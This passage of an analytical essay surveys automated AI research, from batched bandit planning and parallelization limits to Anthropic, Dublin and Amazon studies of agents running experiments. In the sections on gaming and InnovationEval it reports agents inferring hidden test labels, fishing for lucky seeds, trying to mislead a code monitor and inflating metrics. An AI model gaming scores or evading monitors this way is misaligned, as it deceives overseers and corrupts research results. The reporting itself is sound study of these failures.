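Perchet and colleagues also simulated their plan with five batches. With normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, the plan had lower regret than UCB2, a well-known method that used about 50 batches. In other settings, UCB2 generally did better, except when extreme rewards were common. But in a medical study that checks patients six months after treatment, UCB2 could take 28 years because of its extra batches, while the batched plan would take a year and a half.

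These theorems cover less of research than they seem to, mainly because they assume a fixed list of arms. Marin's QK-Norm fix would have been on such a list because the team had considered it before launch, but the Python fault wouldn't have been, and no number of trials on the listed options would have added it. When a result leads to an experiment nobody had thought of, the next round depends on the last in a way the theorems don't cover.

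Each arm's average reward must also stay the same. In Fan and colleagues' work on training speed, the value of moving a model's experts between machines depended on what the agent had already changed. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves results without assuming stable averages, for rewards that an adversary chooses, but the player still picks from given options.

Research projects may also be too small for the guarantee to mean much. With 84 arms and 84 trials, √(*KT*) is 84, so the bound allows an average loss of a full point per trial. But regret is a stricter measure than most experimenters need. It counts the loss from every patient who gets the worse treatment, whereas a bad training run usually wastes only compute, and the best model at the end is what matters.

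### Writing the decisions down first

An experimenter can remove judgments from the middle of a project by making them at the start. A decision table lists the possible results of a run and the action to take after each. For the invented project that raises the share of mathematics in a model's training data to 20%, it might look like this:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic at least 43, reading at least 62.5 | Adopt the mixture and try 30% mathematics |
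| Arithmetic from 40 to 43, reading at least 62.5 | Repeat with new random seeds |
| Arithmetic below 40 or reading below 62.5 | Go back to 10% and try different mathematics texts |
| The run crashes, the loss diverges or a score is missing | Stop and wake the agent |

A script can apply this table overnight. The experimenter can extend it by writing another table for each of the three ordinary results. For a project with four successive runs, they have to plan one first run, three possible second runs, nine third runs and 27 fourth runs, or 40 in all. The script carries out only four of these, one at each step. The runs still happen one after another, but the experimenter only has to make judgments when writing the plan and interpreting the outcome.

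If the experimenter has enough machines, they can also run all 40 at once and look up the path afterwards. With four-hour runs, the choices are:

| Method | Runs | Rounds | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 4 | 4 | 16 hours |
| Two steps at a time | 8 | 2 | 8 hours |
| Every branch at once | 40 | 1 | 4 hours |

Planning two steps at a time means launching one run together with the three runs that could follow it, then repeating this from wherever the results lead. This halves the time for twice the compute, a much better tradeoff than a fourfold speedup for ten times the compute. Covering every branch soon becomes infeasible, because *k* steps with *b* possible results each require (*b*ᵏ − 1)/(*b* − 1) runs. Ten steps with three possible results each would require 29,524 runs.

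An experimenter who can guess the results needs far fewer runs. If the most likely result at each step has a 70% chance, they could launch only the four runs on the most likely path. All four would be the right ones about 34% of the time (0.7³), and in most other cases some of the work would still be useful. Branches may also share runs, which lowers the total.

Experimenters can run branches side by side only if they can specify each run without the previous one's output. Two of Marin's six fixes started from the same checkpoint, so the team could have tried them at the same time with enough machines. But a run that continues from the weights of an earlier run has to wait for that run to finish. A decision table still works in that case, because the script can start the second run when the first one ends.

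The main weakness of a table is that its choices rest on less information. No table of scores would have exposed the wrong Python installation. The last row of the example table helps catch obvious failures, but it would miss a broken evaluation that produced a healthy-looking score. Successive halving has the same weakness because it is a compact decision table, with a single rule that covers every possible set of scores.

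### Two limits on parallel research

Similar limits apply to research across a whole company or field. Trammell's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), starts by contrasting production with research. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

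Trammell argues that there is a ceiling on how fast research can progress at any given time, however many researchers there are, and that raising it takes "parallelization technology", such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Standard models of economic growth have no such ceiling, because in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, automated research could accelerate as explosively as in those models. If it lags behind, the acceleration would be slower, or automation might only raise the growth rate once.

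Nobody can get past the ceiling by running every possible experiment. Even if each weight in a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store. The 40-run plan has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Trammell identifies two more practical limits.

Computations inside an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell uses "serial depth" for this chain of computations, which is different from a chain of judgments. Marin's training program made more than 190,000 updates to the weights, each of which needed the result of the previous one, while the team made about ten judgments. Faster chips would have shortened the run but not reduced the number of judgments, which a decision table might have done.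 The length of the chain of computations therefore doesn't show how long a chain of reasoning an agent has to sustain.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Copies of one model can share code and notes easily, but they share biases too and may converge on the same ideas. Coordination is simple in the 40-run plan because one planner assigns every run, but it is harder when nobody has a list of what to try.

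Trammell's argument is theoretical, and the essay describes the size of the effect as barely studied. It proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, while the supply of compute for experiments kept growing as before. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. With 900 times as much thinking available, they guessed that progress would be perhaps 2 to 20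 times as fast.

In the one-at-a-time version of the 84-run project, judgments take only about 14 of some 350 hours, so thinking 30 times as fast would save about 4%. Any larger gain has to come from running better experiments, smaller ones, or more of them at once.

The researchers disagreed widely about how large those gains could be. One thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while another thought it would make that part ten times as fast. Small experiments are easy to run in parallel, but some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. Estimates of the speedup from better experiment design ranged from about 10% to fivefold. Another researcher doubted that more workers would mean more projects, saying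 "Maybe it's just really hard to divide up the work between them".

The five researchers' emphasis on compute points to a real limit on using more runs to reduce the number of rounds. Abundant AI labor would make a 40-run plan easy to write, but running every branch would still take ten times the compute of the sequential path, and one researcher said experiments were already waiting in a backlog. The five are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, drawn from the interviewers' professional networks, and they were speculating about a scenario none of them had seen.

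## Alignment experiments run by agents that start afresh

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They often do this by training a model in a new way, then measuring whether, for example, it lies less often or refuses more harmful requests. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of Claude agents did this work for days at a time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), nine agents organized their own work on a single problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August), the agents began a new session for every experiment.

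### One experiment, one session

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, or unwanted behaviors, that public benchmarks can measure. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). For each, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve.

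Four agents began by searching the literature and writing a shared survey of methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Each agent repeated this loop:

1. It reads the survey, a leaderboard of all the methods tried so far, and its own memory file of what it has tried and how that scored.
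2. It searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
3. It writes a short paper that describes the method and the reasons for it, without any results.
4. A monitor, which is also a language model, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
5. The program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the score and the code to a forum that the whole team can read.

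Each iteration is a new session. The harness freezes the short paper before training so that the agent can't invent a new rationale after seeing the score. Agents can't write the training answers themselves or take them from a stronger model, because then they could teach the small model to imitate a better one. They also can't use benchmark questions.

The teams proposed between 44 and 221 methods per failure, or roughly 9 to 44 per agent. If every choice depended on the result before it, the busiest project would have had a serial decision depth of about 44 over roughly two days.

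### How the score works

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions) over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero.

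The evaluator also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check is loose because each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so a score has to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator rejects the method. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The paper's later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, fairly describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

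### Results on ten failures

The table gives the best valid result for each failure. For the seven failures on which human researchers submitted ideas, the last column gives the time a team took to beat the best of those ideas.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 9.7 |
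| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 7.4 |

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to test further, so the benchmark no longer provides independent evidence about those methods.

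A cleaner test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model grades the conversation. The chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

Much of the climb up the leaderboards may have brought little real improvement. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods on each of these two failures, too few to show that the gains flatten. But one audited method from the bottom of the deception leaderboard scored 8.1, so a method with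 a small positive benchmark score can still be worse than no training.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Even an agent with excellent notes could not have discovered this from its own scores.

### What the files carried between sessions

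To find out which parts of the harness helped, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some of them removed. They compared the best result among the first 150 scored methods:

| Set-up | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a review prepared in advance | 29.4% |

Without the forum, an agent couldn't see what the other four had found. It still had its memory file, the survey and the web, and the team reached nearly three quarters of the full set-up's score. This is the closest the study comes to testing an agent's private notes on their own. The evidence is weak, because each row is a single run and repeats of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps between rows. For instance, the score rose from 23.3% to 29.4% without the internet, but removing the internet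 probably didn't cause the rise.

The study didn't test agents without the memory file or agents that kept one long session, so it can't show whether starting afresh helped or hurt. It does show that work can accumulate this way. Scores rose during the search on all ten failures, even though each session began with an empty context.

The agents could also change methods. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they started mostly with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Around the middle of the search they moved to preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because it was scoring higher. Later sessions could learn the reason for the change only from the files.

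However, the files didn't need to contain much for this to work. The leaderboard ranked every method and the forum held the code for each, so a new session could make progress by copying the best program and changing one part, without knowing why the team had abandoned other approaches.

Some of the notes contained much more than scores. Midway through the sycophancy search, an agent added a survey entry on how to stop a model from losing general abilities during training. The entry has a four-step recipe and settings for the method, which is meant for a small model whose capability scores have little room left to fall. Any of the five agents could use the entry in a later session without rereading the papers behind it.

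Averaged over the ten searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The other three quarters, which contained most of the sequential decisions, added the remaining 20%. A team with time for only ten iterations per agent would probably have got most of the result.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of a problem people may face when AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. A weak model labels training data, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model may copy the weak model's mistakes or use its own abilities to do better.

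The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes, with a forum for sharing findings and a shared store for code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

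Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The 800 hours come to about 89 per agent, enough for at least 44 consecutive runs. Unlike the August harness, this one didn't require a new session for each attempt, so the result is better evidence for sharing records among agents than for keeping notes between sessions.

During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents those records through a database with keyword search, through a remote search tool, and by copying every finding into each agent's sandbox. Copying worked best, because an agent that browses files can come across a result it wouldn't have known to look for. With the search tool, agents still mostly typed keywords.

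The methods did less well on problems other than the one the agents had used to find them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, after some retuning. The next best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. In the summary they call it the agents' most effective method, but in the study they identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97. The method relied on the strong model's preference between two answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences too crudely.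 They tried only one method, so the failure may not be typical, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on small models as a finished result.

### How much to tell the agents

Wen and colleagues first had their agents repeat a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a short trial, training in full, and analyzing the results. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow led them to train in full before checking it. Without the workflow, they designed a small experiment to check the assumption and trained in full only if it held.

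This finding comes from development runs, and the researchers didn't confirm it at full scale. The August harness fixes the order of steps within an iteration, and its agents still made progress on every failure. A fixed loop can evidently work, but nobody has compared that loop with a free one on the same task.

When the agents in the weak-to-strong study chose their own starting points, all nine soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, kept the ideas varied and produced faster progress and a higher final score.

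The agents did much worse when Claude gave them more specific guidance by generating a large pool of detailed ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents kept using compute on them when they would otherwise have changed direction after a bad early result.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they gave agents ideas from human researchers. They ran 21 teams on jailbreaks: seven without a human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent got a different one. Giving agents different ideas made the early search more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams had mostly settled on one family of methods. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

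The shared leaderboard may have encouraged this, since every new session sees the top scores before it chooses a method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Concentrating on one approach did little visible harm in these searches, where the popular approach kept improving, but it could waste most of a project's budget if an early top score were misleading.

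Chen and colleagues also tried forcing agents to be original by rejecting any proposal that a judge model found unsurprising. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In Petri audits, the best of them was much safer than the best ordinary method on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy.

### The comparison with human researchers

For the August study, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). These are wall-clock hours for a team of five agents, so the average is about 32 agent-hours.

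The comparison favors the agents because they got feedback after every attempt, while the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise anything. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The scoring rule put single attempts at a particular disadvantage. Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias. An idea can score zero because one benchmark failed to improve or because the method failed the capability check. Someone who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

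Anthropic's summary of the August study makes the difference look even larger. It reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The summary also puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one, so the best human proposal must have closed between 60 and 70% of the gap.

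The human baseline in the weak-to-strong study is stronger in one way, because its two researchers had a week to adjust their methods. But they were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents had far more working hours and could invent their own. Both studies show that agents can try many ideas cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, compared with $150 for a researcher. Neither study shows how the agents would compare with people who had the same number of attempts.

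### How agents gamed the scores

Agents in both studies looked for ways to raise the score without improving the method. In the weak-to-strong study, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Agents given code to judge ran it against their own tests to get the answer.

The agents also worked out hidden test labels from the scoring service. An agent would pick the five predictions it was least sure of, change one at a time, and see whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions didn't stop this unless the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying the entries that used them.

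In one trick particularly relevant to long chains of experiments, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation of models. Each generation built on luck as well as real improvement. Because agents could submit as often as they liked, the test set for the headline result of 0.97 was in effect part of the search. The results on mathematics and code are therefore more trustworthy than that result.

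The August harness kept held-out data under a separate user account and checked code before training. Even so, a later review of 1,601 methods found cheating attempts in 39, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. A language model found these attempts by reading the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, so it might have missed agents that hid their intentions better.

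### A week on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop for seven days on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each model had a team of 12 agents, with eight GPUs per agent. The agents had to improve ten kinds of behavior at once, this time measured by Petri over 548 conversations per trained model.

An ordinary geometric mean would have given zero to any method that left one behavior unchanged. The researchers used a softer rule. If *k* of the ten behaviors improve,

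score = (*k*/10) × the geometric mean of the gap closed on those *k*

A score of 20% can mean that all ten gaps closed by about a fifth, or that five closed by about two fifths.

| | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Best valid score after two hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| After one day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| After three days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
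| After seven days | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Submissions after the winner | 41 | 112 |

The scores in the two columns aren't comparable, because each is relative to a different starting model. On the 32B model, agents were still finding improvements on the seventh day, so a chain of short sessions can remain productive for most of a week. On the 72B model, they found none in the last 80 hours. A simple rule for stopping after a long plateau would have saved nearly half the computing time.

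The agents could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more. The best raw score on the 32B model was 48.0%, but the harness rejected that version for refusing too many harmless requests. This problem was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections on that model, and both winners only just passed the check. The harness limited refusals because the researchers had foreseen this shortcut, and it would have had no limit on a side effect that nobody had foreseen.

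In a separate trial on a model closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, its best mixture of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This worked better than transferring a method to Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent searched on the model it was trying to improve. The 65% is again the best of many attempts on the audit that guided the search. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

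### What longer runs would change

Even the week-long searches consisted of many separate experiments. Twelve agents made 341 submissions on the 32B model, so each agent submitted about once every six hours. On the 72B model, each submitted about once every nine hours. In the main August experiments, an agent completed each experiment in one session, from proposal to score, and polled the evaluator for the result. The memory file carried information from one experiment to the next. No agent had to stop during a run and rely on the file two days later to decide what to do with that run.

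Longer runs would also make the same search much slower. The team working on deception proposed 163 methods, about 33 per agent. If each training run took two days instead of 30 minutes, 33 in a row would take more than two months. The agents would have to choose methods more carefully instead of trying almost anything and keeping what scored well. Repeating a run that gave a misleading result would also take far longer.

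Chen and colleagues expect this to become a practical problem for alignment research. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether a method will work, and looking for quick measurements that predict the results of slow ones. Like successive halving, these approaches depend on early evidence ranking the options correctly. They also require a final measurement to predict, and there may be no benchmark for rare or newly discovered failures.

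## Where long chains of judgment go wrong

Anthropic's agents could make bad choices without losing much time, because each attempt took about half an hour of training and ended in a score. A ten-week project at University College Dublin comes closer to a long chain of decisions, each building on the last. Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a single agent that designed an image classifier, and lists the result of nearly every idea the agent tried.

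### About a hundred hypotheses in a row

The agent worked on a vision transformer, an image-recognition network. Most vision transformers compare different parts of an image with one another, but this one could compare only channels, the features that the network computes across the whole image. Few published recipes fit that design, so Safdar and Saadeldin expected some of the agent's intuitions to be wrong and wanted to see how it would respond.

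In each cycle, the agent changed one thing and submitted one job. If accuracy rose, the changed design became the "champion", the baseline for later changes. Otherwise the agent reversed the change. The project began on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and finally to the much larger ImageNet-1K.

Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks, a waiting share of 0.9. The true share is probably higher. The other 10% would be 168 hours, or 1.7 hours per hypothesis, but in their account of a typical cycle the agent edits the code in under a minute and reads the result in seconds. Even at five minutes per hypothesis, the waiting share would be above 0.99. Most of the waiting must have been for training, because the project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and ran one job at a time on at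 most two GPUs, which would take at least 1,200 of the 1,680 hours.

The actual serial decision depth is about 100 if everything between one result and the next launch counts as one judgment. The required depth was lower because a rejected change left the champion as it was. At the end of the first phase, for example, the agent rejected 12 hypotheses in a row, all measured against the same champion. With 12 GPUs, someone could have tested them all in an afternoon. Counting only the changes the agent accepted gives a depth of about 35, though it may also have learned something from the rejected ones.

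### Twenty-nine tries and six small gains

The first change did most of the work. The agent added a feedforward layer, a small network that further processes the output of each attention step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 91.1%. That was about 80% of everything the project would gain on this dataset. Progress then slowed sharply:

| Hypotheses | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
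|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

The last six gains were 0.68, 0.13, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 points. CIFAR-10's standard test set has 10,000 images, so a gain of 0.01 points is one more correctly classified image. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't repeat every accepted change with new random seeds, so some of these gains may be luck. The agent also applied its own rule inconsistently, accepting the change that gained 0.01 points but later rejecting another with the same gain.

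Accuracy had plateaued at 95% even though there were still improvements to find. In the next phase, the agent raised it from 95.10% to 96.59% over another 21 recorded hypotheses, removing about 30% of the remaining errors. Before this phase, Safdar and Saadeldin had given the agent access to research papers, allowed it to change the model's code more freely, and told it to cite a source for each idea or say that it had none. The share of hypotheses that changed code rather than settings rose from 2 in 42 to 16 in 21. Because Safdar and Saadeldin made all three changes to the setup at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the papers.

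### A written plan to change direction

In the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet phases, every hypothesis the agent proposed extended its best design so far, and it never went back to an earlier branch, even during long plateaus. After a bold idea failed, it made several cautious proposals in a row, although the instructions allowed another bold one. It also ignored several suggestions in its brief, including a test of how much results varied between random seeds, which would have shown which of its small gains were real.

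The clearest case came in the final phase, when the agent tested 18 hypotheses on ImageNet and accepted two. The larger gain was 0.26 points, from a version of a published method that simplifies attention. This change made the model 20% bigger. The next five hypotheses were small variations on it, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly noted the problem in its log, with lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the next turn. The sixth hypothesis used a different kind of operator. It crashed at launch, so the agent repaired it and tried again. It failed too, and the team ended the project.

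The notes already contained the right diagnosis, so better notes wouldn't have helped here. Nothing made the next proposal follow from that diagnosis. A simple script could have done so by blocking a sixth variation after five failures.

The other costly error came from settings that the agent had tuned on the small model and carried over to the larger one without checking:

| Setting | Small model on CIFAR-10 | Larger model on CIFAR-100 |
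|---|---|---|
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Restoring it gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing (less extreme target answers) | Removing it gained 0.13 | Restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping layers at random) | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

The agent retuned these settings only after a person told it to. Restoring mixup and label smoothing supplied 1.07 of the 2.03 points that it gained in the whole CIFAR-100 phase, so more than half of that progress consisted of undoing earlier decisions. This is an error that propagates, in the sense used earlier. Each decision was right when the agent made it, but its notes didn't limit the finding to the small model. (The dataset and parts of the evaluation changed along with the model's size, so size may not be the reason for the reversals.)

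### What people contributed

Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each one added.

| Intervention | What it added |
|---|---|
| Wrote the brief, the limits and the working procedure | The problem |
| Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | A repair to the harness |
| Gave it papers to search and more freedom to change code | Tools and a wider range of options |
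| Moved to a larger model and told the agent to retune its settings | A judgment that old findings might no longer hold |
| Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes | A judgment that the current direction was exhausted |
| Required a full reading of the log and introduced a summary of lessons | Better memory |
| Required bold hypotheses and suggested five directions | A judgment about where to look |
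| Moved to ImageNet | A harder problem |
| Ended the project | A judgment that more attempts weren't worthwhile |

Safdar and Saadeldin describe the interventions as strategic and say the agent made all the tactical decisions. That seems fair, but the agent's worst failures were strategic. Four of the nine interventions supplied a judgment that the agent hadn't made or hadn't acted on. The five suggested directions were especially influential, since the agent later tried a version of each. People also made the large changes of direction in the *Deep Researcher Agent* projects.

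Making four judgments in ten weeks takes very little human labor, but someone also spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns while the project was active. If they did this every day, it took 70 to 140 hours.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in two systems that Amazon used to improve book recommendations. Over twelve weeks, agents ran more than 220 experiments. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs in one system and 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU in the other.

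Both systems kept a file of findings that carried over between runs. The cheap system's file contained a finding that training for 100 passes through the data caused overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), with an instruction not to test this again. The agent tested it at least six more times anyway, reasoning that the context was now different. The expensive system wasted about five experiments on ideas already recorded as failures.

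The agent's reasoning had some basis, since the Dublin project shows that a change of context can reverse a finding. But the agent seems to have treated the possibility of a change as enough reason to run the test. A more useful entry would state what would have to change to justify another test.

The agents also continued in directions that had stopped working. One made five attempts in a row to improve an architecture, and the scores stayed within 0.008 of each other. In another run, 11 consecutive experiments failed because the evaluation program couldn't finish within its ten-minute limit, and the agent kept going until a person intervened. The agent learned nothing about the model from those 11 experiments, so the chain had almost no useful depth.

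Chandran and colleagues dealt with stagnation in the expensive system by adding a second agent, the Criticizer. A script calls it only if the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It reads the history and writes a few sentences that suggest a different area to search, and the main agent turns them into code. The most useful message came after several attempts to combine the same compressed data in new ways. The Criticizer wrote that the gap was "an input representation problem" and recommended describing each book by which other books people bought with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in the next three experiments. (The score measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to one they bought before.)

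| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of engineers' work by hand | 3.79% |
| Agent that changes settings | 3.73% |
| Agent that rewrites the program | 4.17% |
| The same, with an agent that repairs code before launch | 5.48% |
| The same, with the Criticizer | 6.90% |

This is weaker evidence for the Criticizer than it looks, because Chandran and colleagues added the agents one after another during the same campaign, so each row also benefits from all the experiments before it. The 6.90% is also the model's best result across 11 evaluation dates, and its average was 6.18%. The Criticizer used Claude Opus 4.6 and the main agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the improvement may have come from a different model, a different question, or both.

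In the cheap system, people changed the agent's direction between runs. The agent did nearly all its useful work in the first phase, when it raised a score for the similarity of books within each group from 0.348 to 0.691. Three later phases, each with a new direction, raised the score only to 0.735. The agent also found that it could raise the score by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, many containing a single book, and people had to add limits to stop it.

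One episode suggests that agents can sometimes make strategic judgments on their own. While testing an unrelated idea in the expensive system, the main agent noticed that 83% of the catalog had no usable data because nobody had bought those books together with others. Without being asked, it built a fallback that used the books' text descriptions, and coverage rose almost sixfold. The agent could see the problem because its instructions included statistics about the data, which is a good reason to give agents more than a score.

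### Failures that need no long chain

Several recent tests suggest that agents still have trouble on projects with fewer steps or more freedom. They should do better on such projects if their problem is forgetting what they have learned or following a search rule that limits them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The published method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and had to propose ideas, implement them and interpret the results.

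Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting existing methods, but it made training much slower. Its share falls to 15% if the methods are compared after similar training times and the part of the gain that came from outside the task's rules is excluded. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckier results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

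A lack of ideas can't be the only problem, because newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after misreading several negative results. An experienced researcher might have suspected a bug first, though that is easier to say when you know the method works.

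InnovationEval has so far used only one published method as its target, and another method might be easier to rediscover. Fable 5 may also have been an unlucky choice of model. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

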